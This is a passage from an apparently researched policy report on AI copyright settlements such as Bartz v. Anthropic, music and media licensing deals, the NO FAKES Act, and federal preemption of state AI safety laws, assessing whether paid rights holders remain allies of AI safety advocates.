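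The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees, but the judge allowed them about $101.6 million. The novelist Courtney Milan calculated that about $3,127 remains for each claimed book after all costs (reproduced in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). Several late appeals threatened to delay payment. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and a third came from an author who objected, among other things, to the exclusion of unregistered books.

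According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments would go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Milan reported that hers had arrived and that the first instalment was about $2,200 a book, or 70% of the total. Anthropic's last payment into the fund is due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals, though Milan expects authors to get the rest early that year.

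Until then, authors have a small financial interest in Anthropic's survival. Infobae reports that the company raised about $93.5 billion when it listed on the stock market, roughly 62 times the cost of the settlement. An author could therefore campaign for strict limits on Anthropic's next model without much risk to her second cheque.

### How authors and publishers divide the money

According to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025), a book's publisher is usually its "legal owner" and the author, who is entitled to royalties, is its "beneficial owner". By default, each gets half of the settlement payment, except for educational works, where the publishing contract determines the shares. An author who self-published the book or recovered the rights from the publisher is the sole owner and receives the full payment.

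Judge Alsup had worried about a blanket rule like this. According to a report quoted in Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, he suspected the Authors Guild and the publishers' association might agree on an equal split "regardless of the merits of any individual case". Under the final plan, claimants can propose different shares, and a court-appointed official settles disputes they can't resolve themselves.

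The equal split between authors and publishers produces very unequal totals. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so Writer Beware estimates its half at about $21 million before costs, while a novelist with one eligible book will get roughly $1,560. Many authors were furious that publishers would receive anything for books they hadn't written. The Authors Guild reported that in September 2026 some publishers had to amend their claims because they had mistakenly asked for 100% of the money.

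Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, owns the copyright in its novels and could have kept its share of an AI copyright settlement. It is giving that money to the novelists instead, according to Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026). The novelist James Lowder said that writers had discussed it with the company for months, and he gave particular credit to R.A. Salvatore, one of its best-known authors.

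If settlement money earns a developer any goodwill, it is probably mostly from large publishers, because a $1,560 payment is unlikely to change an author's opinion of AI. But a publisher with thousands of titles also has the most to gain from another lawsuit, so it has a reason to keep fighting.

### The main deals and what became of them

News companies were among the first to sign. In May 2024, News Corp agreed a five-year deal with OpenAI, which its own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, valued at more than $250 million, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. That November, its book publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a title for a three-year training licence. Authors could refuse the offer, but many musicians say they haven't been given that choice.

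Music deals have changed products the most. In September 2026, Suno released its first models built with licensed music from Warner, BMG and Believe. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno will retire all its earlier models, as it promised Warner when they settled. Warner thus secured the withdrawal of existing models, which authors didn't get from Anthropic. A private contract can force an AI company to take a product off the market, though Suno had a replacement ready and may have lost little by agreeing.

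In addition to its deal with Udio, Universal has launched an AI music platform with the voice company ElevenLabs. Angelo (2026) describes such agreements in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. Udio has also signed a deal with the independent publisher Kobalt, according to the Los Angeles Times.

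Disney agreed to license about 250 characters for OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Little more than three months later, in March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and the two companies ended the partnership. They had never finalised the agreement and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney's $1B OpenAI deal ends as Sora shuts down* (2026). Disney lost its potential stake in OpenAI's success because of a business decision that had nothing to do with regulation.

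| Deal | Form of payment | Term or status |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, May 2024 | Cash and credits | Five years, to 2029 |
| The New York Times and Amazon, May 2025 | Annual fee | Several years |
| Authors and publishers with Anthropic, September 2025 | One-off settlement | Approved July 2026; first payments in November |
| Universal and Udio, October 2025 | Settlement and licence; artists' terms undisclosed | Universal still suing Suno |
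| Warner and Suno, November 2025 | Settlement and a share of revenue | Licensed models on sale since September 2026 |
| Disney and OpenAI, December 2025 | Warrants | Ended March 2026, before completion |

### Have paid rights holders gone quiet?

When Disney and OpenAI announced their deal, the law professor Matthew Sag predicted that AI companies and content owners were moving from total war to "a negotiated partition of the world", as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. The deal collapsed, but the prediction partly holds elsewhere, since owners now cooperate with the AI companies that pay them and sue those that don't.

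The same week Disney announced its deal with OpenAI, it sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging copyright infringement, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025). It sent another to ByteDance in February 2026. Disney, Universal Pictures and Warner Bros. are also suing the Chinese developer MiniMax, and in May a judge refused to dismiss their case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026).

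News companies have behaved similarly. Five months after News Corp made its deal with OpenAI, its subsidiaries sued the AI search company Perplexity. The New York Times kept up its case against OpenAI after licensing its articles to Amazon, and sued Perplexity in December 2025.

In music, Universal and Sony filed a new suit in September 2026 alleging that Suno's latest model still infringes their rights. The music publishing arms of Universal and Warner are suing Anthropic over song lyrics and compositions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. Warner can therefore earn royalties from Suno while suing a frontier developer.

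Rights holders have a commercial reason to keep suing. A licence is worth more if every developer needs one, and developers would have little reason to renew if courts decided that all training was fair use. Licensing deals also help rights holders argue their case. The Human Artistry Campaign cites them as proof that a market for authorised use is viable, according to IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft*. Payment may therefore make rights holders more eager for strict copyright law, but it gives them no similar reason to want safety tests.

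Rights holders have changed their tone towards AI more than their litigation. Warner sued Suno in 2024, and by May 2026 Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, was complaining about "AI resistance". The Los Angeles Times' *Disney has fought AI firms over copyright* (2026) reports that in November Disney was testing AI-made lyric videos with the start-up OpenArt. OpenArt's customers can choose from several companies' models, including Google's Veo and ByteDance's Seedream, although Disney had threatened both companies over copyright. Disney was also investing in OpenArt and four other AI companies through a start-up programme.

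A week later, Disney announced a partnership with Adobe to build AI models tailored to its films and characters (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). A studio in this position wants strong protection for its characters and cheap access to good AI tools. It might well support a law against copying and oppose one that delayed new models.

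There is no clear sign that payment has reduced these companies' support for AI safety advocates, but they had given little support to begin with. Before the film and music deals, Hollywood's studios had stayed out of the fight over SB 1047, and no studio or record label was on the official lists of SB 53's supporters. A company that backed safety bills and stopped after it was paid would be much better evidence that payment reduces support.

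Licensing deals could also soften newspapers' coverage of AI. In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Its owner, News Corp, was then in the third year of a contract with OpenAI, so the money didn't prevent that story, though it might have discouraged others. A fair study would compare licensed newspapers' coverage of AI before and after their deals with coverage in similar unlicensed papers over the same months. Looking only at licensed papers could mislead, because so many alarming things happened in AI in 2026.

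The cancellation of a film about Sam Altman raises the same suspicion. Amazon's studio dropped the nearly finished film, directed by Luca Guadagnino, after Amazon signed a $50 billion deal with OpenAI, according to Walker (2026), in *Amazon Ditches Sam Altman Movie After Signing $50bn OpenAI Deal*. But Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, note that Amazon hasn't given a reason, and studios abandon films for many reasons. If the deal was the cause, the pressure came from the studio's owner, a technology company with far more at stake than a licence fee. Filmmakers who work for such owners could lose a film critical of an AI company even if they have licensed nothing themselves.

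### Bartz after the settlement

Bartz, the first-named plaintiff against Anthropic, signed the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" statement in January 2026, four months after the parties settled, and that October she published her essay calling on artists to resist the AI oligarchs. The essay is better evidence that the settlement didn't end her interest in regulation, because it calls for AI regulation in general, while the statement demands licensing, which an author might be expected to want.

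Bartz's example shows that payment doesn't always silence people, but it is weak evidence of how often it does. The settlement's administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 people and companies that might be owed money. If 99% of them never mentioned AI again, almost 6,000 would still be speaking out, and a journalist could easily find one. Bartz was also unusually likely to continue, since she had already spent a year publicly suing an AI company and has a new thriller that deals with AI.

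The judge awarded her $15,000 for representing the other authors, down from the $50,000 requested, in addition to her share for her books. None of this money depends on how well Claude sells, so it should be the form of payment least likely to silence anyone. Her conduct is therefore not evidence of how a label with a share of Suno's revenue would act.

The settlement has accidentally created a better test of whether payment makes authors less likely to campaign on AI. Some authors got nothing because their publisher had failed to register their copyright, while others with the same publisher qualified. Whether the publisher registered a copyright probably has little to do with the author's views on AI. A researcher could therefore compare how often authors in each group go on to sign petitions or write to legislators about AI safety. If the paid authors do so less often, payment may be the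 reason, but missing out on $3,000 might also have made the unpaid authors angrier than they would otherwise have been.

### Creators who don't control the terms

The person who made a work often has no say in the deal that licenses it. The Los Angeles Times reported in September 2026 that none of the companies licensing music to AI generators had disclosed what artists will earn or how many have opted in. Matt Evans, a brass player from Pasadena, told the newspaper he feared his recordings could be reused without further payment. In June, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they licensed recordings its members had played on without paying the musicians or telling the union which recordings were involved. The labels have asked the court to dismiss the case.

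That month, about 30 organisations of artists, songwriters and managers published an open letter criticising how labels and music publishers negotiate AI deals. *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals* (Houghton, 2026) describes two practices they object to. Labels send letters to artists with existing contracts, saying they will be opted into AI uses unless they object. New artists have to accept broad AI clauses to get a contract.

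The groups want companies to promise publicly not to opt artists in by default, not to make AI clauses compulsory, and not to use an artist's work, voice or likeness without informed consent and fair pay. They want consent to cover a specific use, and they want companies to tell artists how to withdraw it. They also want to know what percentage of revenue goes to the artist, the label and the AI company. Suno says it is developing products built around individual artists, who could choose whether to take part, according to Reuters' *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). For future products, that would meet part of what the groups want, but it wouldn't give artists a choice about recordings that labels have already licensed.

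Musicians who dislike their label's deal still have a grievance after the label has been paid, so they may remain available as allies to AI safety advocates for longer. But their complaint is now partly against their own labels, and the union's lawyers are spending their time on that. Advocates who side with the musicians could lose any help the labels might have given, and musicians could see advocates who work with the labels as complicit.

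Opting artists in by default also gives them a financial interest they never chose. A singer whose label shares its Suno income with her will earn slightly more if Suno grows, even if she wishes the company didn't exist. The sum may be too small to change her politics. A star with a large catalogue might earn enough to be swayed, and campaigners want the support of stars most.

### Ben Affleck's AI company

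A few creators have a far larger stake in AI than any royalty would give them. The actor and director Ben Affleck founded InterPositive in 2022 to make AI tools for editing and finishing films. Netflix bought the company for $587 million and took on its 16 engineers, researchers and creative staff, with Affleck as a senior adviser, according to Business Today. Affleck's own share of the price may have been smaller. He has also signed on to the Creators Coalition on AI.

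Affleck could sincerely demand consent and payment for training data and still sell his own AI product, InterPositive. Filmmakers use it to build a model from their own production's daily footage, and the model can then relight a shot or add visual effects. A production that owns its footage can do this without taking anyone else's film. The coalition has never asked its members to avoid AI. Affleck founded InterPositive three years before the coalition existed, so anyone who recruited him could have known about his financial interest in AI.

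Affleck told TIME that he doesn't fear for his own job but does worry about how the industry uses AI and whether it has appropriate guardrails. His interests are most likely to differ from other creators' on employment. Tools that make finishing a film cheaper may leave less work for effects artists and editors, and a union that sought limits on them would be asking Netflix to restrict a business it had just bought. A law requiring frontier developers to test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons would probably cost InterPositive nothing, so his new position gives him little reason to oppose one.

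## Would US rights holders trade state AI laws for likeness and licensing rights?

No major American creators' union or rights holder has publicly offered to give up state AI safety laws in return for a national likeness right, but some might accept that exchange if Congress proposed it. In May 2025, 33 creative organisations opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium offered them nothing in return. In March 2026 the White House again proposed to override state AI laws, but added likeness protection. SAG-AFTRA, the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and the Recording Academy responded favourably.

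The NO FAKES Act contains the likeness protection that rights holders want, and it has the support of unions, record labels and studios as well as OpenAI and YouTube. The bill would leave state AI safety laws in place. The danger for AI safety advocates is that Congress might pass it as part of a larger bill that overrides them.

### What the NO FAKES Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every individual a property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It defines a replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. The definition covers only recordings in which the person did not perform, or real performances altered so much that their fundamental character changed. It excludes sampling and remastering that the copyright owner has authorised.

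A living person could license this right but not sell it. A licence could last up to ten years and would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A licence for anyone under 18 could last up to five years and would need a court's approval. These rules wouldn't apply to licences under a union contract that covers replicas, so SAG-AFTRA could negotiate different terms with the studios. The right would last ten years after a person's death. Heirs could then renew it every five years, up to a total of 70 years, if the person's voice or likeness was still in authorised public use, for example on an old album that was still on sale.

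The bill makes people liable for publishing a replica, not for making one in private, and only if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. A company that supplies an AI tool is liable only if it designed the tool mainly to replicate specific people without permission, the tool has little other commercial use, or the company promotes it for that purpose. The bill expressly protects the makers of all other tools from liability for replicas that users publish.

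Suppose a man uses a general-purpose video generator to make an advertisement in which a famous actress seems to recommend a diet pill, then uploads it to a video platform. He would owe her $5,000 or her actual losses plus his profits, whichever was greater. The generator's developer would owe her nothing. The actress could notify the platform, which would have to remove the video as soon as feasible, along with any later uploads that matched its digital fingerprint. She could also get a subpoena from a court clerk to learn who uploaded it.

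A platform that ignored her would owe $25,000 for the video if it had made a good-faith effort to set up the required procedures. Otherwise, it would owe $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000. The actress could instead claim her actual losses and the platform's profits if they were higher.

The bill conditionally exempts replicas in news, documentaries, biographical works, commentary, satire and parody, unless the material is sexually explicit. It also exempts nonprofit libraries and universities when they act without a commercial purpose.

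### How technology companies came to support it

The 2026 bill is the fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Earlier drafts required platforms to remove replicas after a complaint but gave the person who posted the material no formal way to object. Open-internet groups criticised that omission. The new version lets the poster send a counter-notice. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a complaint or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000.

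The sponsors also made technical changes for music streaming services. The Senate Judiciary Committee then exempted material that players generate inside a video game from the rules on user uploads. Companies that host or stream other people's material therefore had several practical reasons to drop their objections, though they haven't said publicly which change mattered most to them. The protection for general-purpose tools is probably the most valuable clause for OpenAI, since its products, including ChatGPT, have many uses besides imitating people.

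*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), an announcement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists more than 30 supporters of the bill. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company was "all in". Spotify praised the improvements but said there was more work to do, and the streaming companies' trade body also wanted further changes. The table groups the main supporters by what they stand to gain.

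| Supporters | Main gains | Main concessions |
|---|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA, the National Association of Voice Actors, the American Federation of Musicians, the AFL-CIO | A right to refuse replicas, including in work that no union contract covers | General AI tools escape liability |
| RIAA, Universal, Warner, Sony Music | Power to sue over replicas of artists under exclusive contract | Limits on the length and wording of licences |
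| MPA, Disney | Protected exceptions for documentary and biographical films | Liability if they publish a replica without consent |
| OpenAI, IBM | Protection for makers of general tools | Liability for tools aimed at specific people |
| YouTube, TikTok | No liability if they follow the takedown rules; no general duty to monitor uploads | Prompt removal of replicas and matching copies |

The Authors Guild, the American Medical Association and groups that help victims of sexual abuse also endorsed the bill. No organisation whose main aim is to prevent an AI catastrophe is on the list of endorsers, so safety advocates missed an easy opportunity to support creators.

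Creators and developers in the coalition can be allies on one issue and opponents on another. The Authors Guild supports suits against OpenAI over training but sides with it on replicas. An organisation that wants this bill has a reason to stay on good terms with the technology companies that help it lobby, and some of those companies also want Congress to override state AI laws.

### Free speech and the bill's progress

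Civil-liberties objections centre on the takedown system. To dispute a removal, a person must sign a notarised statement under penalty of perjury and agree that the complainant can sue in federal court. Someone who posted a parody might well leave it offline instead. Even if they do sign, the bill doesn't oblige the platform to restore the video. The $25,000 penalty should deter some false complaints, but the parody's poster would have to go to court to collect it.

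The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026), the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt voted for it despite reservations about free speech, and the Democrat Alex Padilla did so despite reservations about the duties on platforms. On 16 June, Fuster reported that SAG-AFTRA's open letter supporting the bill had 16,000 signatures. The union has never organised anything on that scale for a frontier safety bill.

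Five months later, neither the full Senate nor the House had voted on the bill. Sean Astin, SAG-AFTRA's president, was pressing Congress to pass it along with a federal tax credit for film and television production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He played Samwise Gamgee and Rudy. His toughest role yet* (2026). On 21 November Bryan Lourd, who heads the talent agency CAA, published an essay supporting the bill. He argued that Hollywood "is not afraid of new technology" and wants only a say in how it uses people's identities, TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* reports. He cited voluntary licensing deals as proof that artists and AI companies can agree.

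Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wide support doesn't guarantee a vote. In January 2026, the Senate passed without opposition a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. But the House had left it untouched for ten months when Paris Hilton returned to Washington to lobby for it, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*. Such delays give supporters of a popular small bill a reason to put it into a larger one, where they may have to accept provisions they would not have chosen.

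### Which state laws the NO FAKES Act would override

Federal preemption can be narrow or broad, and a group can favour one without the other. The NO FAKES Act would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. It would exempt claims under state law that existed by 2 January 2025, and state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas. California's two replica laws of 2024 predate the cutoff, but the effect on SB 683, the state's October 2025 likeness law, is less clear.

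This clause doesn't affect SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or any other law on safety plans, testing or incident reports. The Independent Film & Television Alliance, a trade body for smaller film companies, praised the bill's "key preemption clause". The RIAA wants "one national rule" (*Bipartisan Legislation Combating Harmful AI Deepfakes Earns Substantial Backing from Multiple Sectors*, 2026). Both groups were talking about replicas, so their statements aren't evidence that they would give up safety laws.

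The clause does show how these organisations bargain. They accept limits on what states can do about replicas in future because they would gain a national right and keep the state protections they value most. The same reasoning could lead them to accept limits on safety laws, from which they would lose even less.

### The 2025 moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The next day the Human Artistry Campaign, the cross-sector group behind "Stealing Isn't Innovation", wrote to Senate leaders to oppose the moratorium. The letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), said it would threaten state deepfake laws and proposals to stop AI systems from discriminating. It also said that without state laws on training-data disclosure, artists would find it difficult or impossible to prove that a developer had copied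 their work.

SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy, the National Association of Voice Actors and the film crews' union IATSE were among the 33 signatories. The RIAA, a member of the campaign, did not sign, and neither did the MPA. The performers' groups were more willing than the largest companies' trade bodies to oppose preemption in public, though an organisation can have many reasons for not signing a letter.

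The letter mentions "public safety" once, without reference to catastrophic risk, and its specific examples are deepfakes, discrimination and copying. The signatories' main objection is that Congress usually enacts "a baseline of federal protection" before it overrides state rules, and that this proposal had none. A senator could therefore reasonably conclude that they would reconsider if the next proposal protected creators.

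Senator Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a lead sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, soon faced a similar proposal. She and Ted Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium on state AI laws that exempted laws on likeness and child safety. She withdrew her support a day later, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the moratorium.

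Her withdrawal is evidence that an exemption for likeness laws may not be enough to win over the creators' strongest supporters in Congress. But she rejected the deal because its protections were too weak, not because it would have blocked state laws on catastrophic risk, so a stronger exemption might have kept her vote.

### What three organisations said about the White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published recommendations to Congress for a national AI law that would override state AI rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". For creators, it recommended a federal law against unauthorised replicas, with exceptions for free expression. It repeated the administration's view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, but said Congress should leave that question to the courts. It also asked Congress to consider ways for copyright owners to negotiate payment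 from developers.

About three weeks earlier, SAG-AFTRA had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. The union's quoted statement on Trump's framework, a plan for much lighter regulation, is more limited than the headline of TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* suggests. The union "welcomes" the framework and its recognition of human creativity, but uses the words "strongly support" only about the call for a law on digital replicas. It then asks Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act. The quoted passages don't mention state laws, safety testing or superintelligence.

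The union also agreed with the White House that courts should decide disputes over training "without the need for new legislation". At the time, it was sponsoring California's AB 412. The two positions are compatible because the bill would have let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their works, and left courts to decide who should win. But broad preemption might have blocked AB 412, and the union did not raise that problem.

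MPA chairman Charles Rivkin welcomed the framework's encouragement of "both creativity and innovation" and said that strong copyright protection and innovation reinforce each other. He did not comment on preemption.

Only the Recording Academy directly discussed the effect on state laws. It noted that the national standard would not override states' traditional police powers (their general authority to protect the public). It thought this might preserve likeness laws in Tennessee, Illinois and California, and approved of "maintaining state authority" for that reason. It did not discuss what would happen to state laws on AI development, which the framework most clearly aimed to replace.

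None of the three organisations endorsed or opposed the preemption of safety laws, though two of them, SAG-AFTRA and the Recording Academy, had signed the letter against the moratorium ten months earlier. For safety advocates, the most worrying explanation for this silence is that the White House had supplied the baseline the letter demanded. But the framework was only a list of recommendations, whereas the moratorium was one Senate vote away from passing when the groups opposed it. A union that also wants a film tax credit from the same government has good reason to praise what it likes and say nothing about the rest.

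Even so, SAG-AFTRA could have added a sentence saying that states should keep the power to regulate dangerous AI. This would have risked little and been consistent with the declaration the union had just signed. Its silence is modest evidence against the view that the union would put safety laws ahead of its own bill.

### Blackburn's larger offer

A few days before the framework appeared, Blackburn released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would bar states from regulating AI outside a uniform national standard. The draft includes nearly everything rights holders have asked Congress for, along with other duties for AI companies. It incorporates the NO FAKES Act and the TRAIN Act, the second of which would let copyright owners subpoena training records. Under the draft, copying works without permission to train AI would not be fair use.

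This would be a far better bargain for publishers and record labels than the White House's. If training isn't fair use, a developer that wants their catalogues has to buy a licence, and the publishers and labels can set the price. A label that earned licence fees from every developer might consider the loss of state safety laws minor. Actors, who rarely own copyrights, would gain mainly from the replica right.

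The Recording Academy described the draft without endorsing it, and pointed out that it conflicts with the administration's position on training. President Trump would therefore have to accept a copyright rule his administration opposes. Rights holders may never have to decide on this version of the trade, but the draft shows that one of their leading Senate allies sees creators' rights and preemption as parts of one package.

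### The FRONTIER Act, which asks creators for nothing

The main preemption bill in the House doesn't involve creators. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026 that would override some state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

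These are the subjects of the state laws that safety advocates have fought hardest for. One example is Utah's HB 286, for which Joseph Gordon-Levitt testified. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Representative Doug Fiefia, withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could block the bill's requirements for safety plans and incident reports. Fiefia told a conference that three years "is a lifetime in AI". He would leave deepfakes and child safety to the states and have Congress deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

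An actor or a record label would lose little under the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause doesn't mention likeness, and it preserves general state law and rules for people who use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress could weaken state safety laws without offering creators anything, as long as it left alone the state laws that protect them. Creators and safety advocates had a common reason to fight the 2025 moratorium because it threatened both groups, but a bill that spared creators' protections would remove that reason.

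The November 2026 elections made such a bill less likely. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Trahan hasn't released the full text, and President Trump could still veto her bill.

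| Proposal | For creators | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (May 2025) | Nothing | Ten-year block on a broad range of AI laws | Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Replica law; courts decide on training | Overrides state AI rules but spares traditional police powers | Recommendations only |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (March 2026) | NO FAKES Act, TRAIN Act, training not fair use | Bars state AI rules outside a national standard | Unlikely to pass as drafted |
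| NO FAKES Act (May 2026) | National right over replicas | Overrides newer state claims about replicas in expressive works | Awaiting a Senate vote |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Nothing | Blocks new state duties on risk information, audits and incidents | Trahan is rewriting it to spare stricter state laws |

### The statement that would settle it

The decisive test would be a single bill that contained the NO FAKES Act and overrode stronger state laws on frontier AI. SAG-AFTRA, the RIAA and the MPA would each have to tell members of Congress before the vote whether to support it. SAG-AFTRA would be trading the state laws for likeness rights if it supported the bill, or if it praised the replica clause and ignored the rest, as it did in March. Opposing the bill to protect the safety laws would mean risking a measure it has sought for three years.

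A group's reason for its position would matter as much as the position itself. The Recording Academy might oppose such a bill because it endangered Tennessee's voice law, then drop its opposition once the sponsors added an exemption. Safety advocates would learn more from an opposition letter that cited SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since neither protects anyone's voice.

The rewritten FRONTIER Act could provide an easier test in 2027. Trahan's version would preserve stricter state safety laws and give performers no new rights, so a union that lobbied for it over the original would be acting for the sake of safety. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas would be a natural person for the union to approach, since he is a House sponsor of the NO FAKES Act and became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November.

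## Do copyright claims slow frontier AI or make it safer?

AI safety advocates who want to fund creators' lawsuits hope the suits will slow frontier developers. The forum post *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude* suggested that lawsuits "could hinder AI companies from scaling further". An earlier post, *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed*, proposed funding artists to sue OpenAI, much as the investor Peter Thiel had paid for the suit that bankrupted the news site Gawker. The suits have cost developers money but haven't visibly slowed them. Even a decisive win for rights holders might affect developers' choice of training data more than the care they take in training.

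### Five ways a lawsuit could slow a developer

The first is damages. If a US court finds that a developer infringed copyright, a judge or jury sets a sum for each work whose owner registered it in time. The law allows $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the developer infringed wilfully. Damages slow a developer only if they leave it with less to spend on chips and staff.

An injunction, or order to stop, would do more. To get one, the owner must win the case and also show that money can't repair the harm, that the order wouldn't burden the developer disproportionately, and that it wouldn't damage the public interest. Licensing deals help owners prove that a market exists, but they make an injunction harder to get, because an owner who sells licences has already put a price on the harm. On the public interest, the Justice Department has told the court in The New York Times' case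 against OpenAI that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026).

A court can also order the destruction of infringing copies as part of its final judgment. Deleting a dataset does little to a model already trained on it. To order the model destroyed, the court would have to decide that the model's weights are a copy of the works or a device for making copies. In a loose precedent from outside copyright, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with its users' pictures in 2021. But Everalbum was a small company and agreed to the order.

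An appeals court could make data more expensive without an order against any particular developer, by ruling that training requires the copyright owner's permission. Every developer under its jurisdiction would then have to buy licences or do without the works.

A copyright suit can deter investors before any court rules. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up, in 2020. Ross closed in January 2021 and said the suit had kept it from raising money. Investors in large companies are harder to deter. Furlong (2025), in *$1.5 Billion Speed Bump*, recalls that Facebook's share price rose in 2019 after regulators fined it $5 billion, because investors thought the penalty was manageable.

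### The rulings by late 2026

| Case | Holding | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic (California, June 2025) | Training on books is fair use; keeping a library of pirated ones is not | Settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta (California, June 2025) | Training was fair use, because the authors lacked evidence of harm to their market | Meta won on training; the ruling left a claim about sharing pirated files undecided |
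| Thomson Reuters v. Ross (US appeals court, September 2026) | Training a competing search tool on editors' summaries is not fair use | Back in Delaware for trial and damages |
| The New York Times v. OpenAI (New York) | None yet on fair use | Parties awaiting a ruling in November |
| GEMA v. OpenAI (Munich, November 2025) | Song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are unlawful copies | OpenAI is appealing |
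| GEMA v. Suno (Munich, July 2026) | Training on songs and memorising them both infringe | Suno says it will appeal |
| Getty v. Stability AI (London, November 2025) | The model is not an infringing copy | Before the Court of Appeal |

Judge William Alsup's ruling in the Anthropic case gave developers most of what they wanted. He called the training "exceedingly transformative", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He objected to the pirated files, which Anthropic kept as "a central library of all the books in the world", even after deciding never to train on some of them again. Under his reasoning, a developer may train on a book without asking the author if it buys a copy.

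Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but was more sympathetic to authors' arguments. He thought a model trained on books could flood the market with competing ones, reducing sales of the originals without reproducing a sentence of them. He also rejected Meta's claim that making developers pay would harm the public interest, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta won because the plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments", he wrote, as quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. A plaintiff with better evidence of lost sales could therefore win.

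The New York Times may have evidence that AI products substitute for its work. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* describes unsealed documents in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period" for publishers' work. Microsoft recorded that people clicked through to the Times' and Daily News' sites 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. But these figures concern chatbots that answer questions about the news, so a judge could restrict such answers and still allow training. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works and waiting for a ruling in early November.

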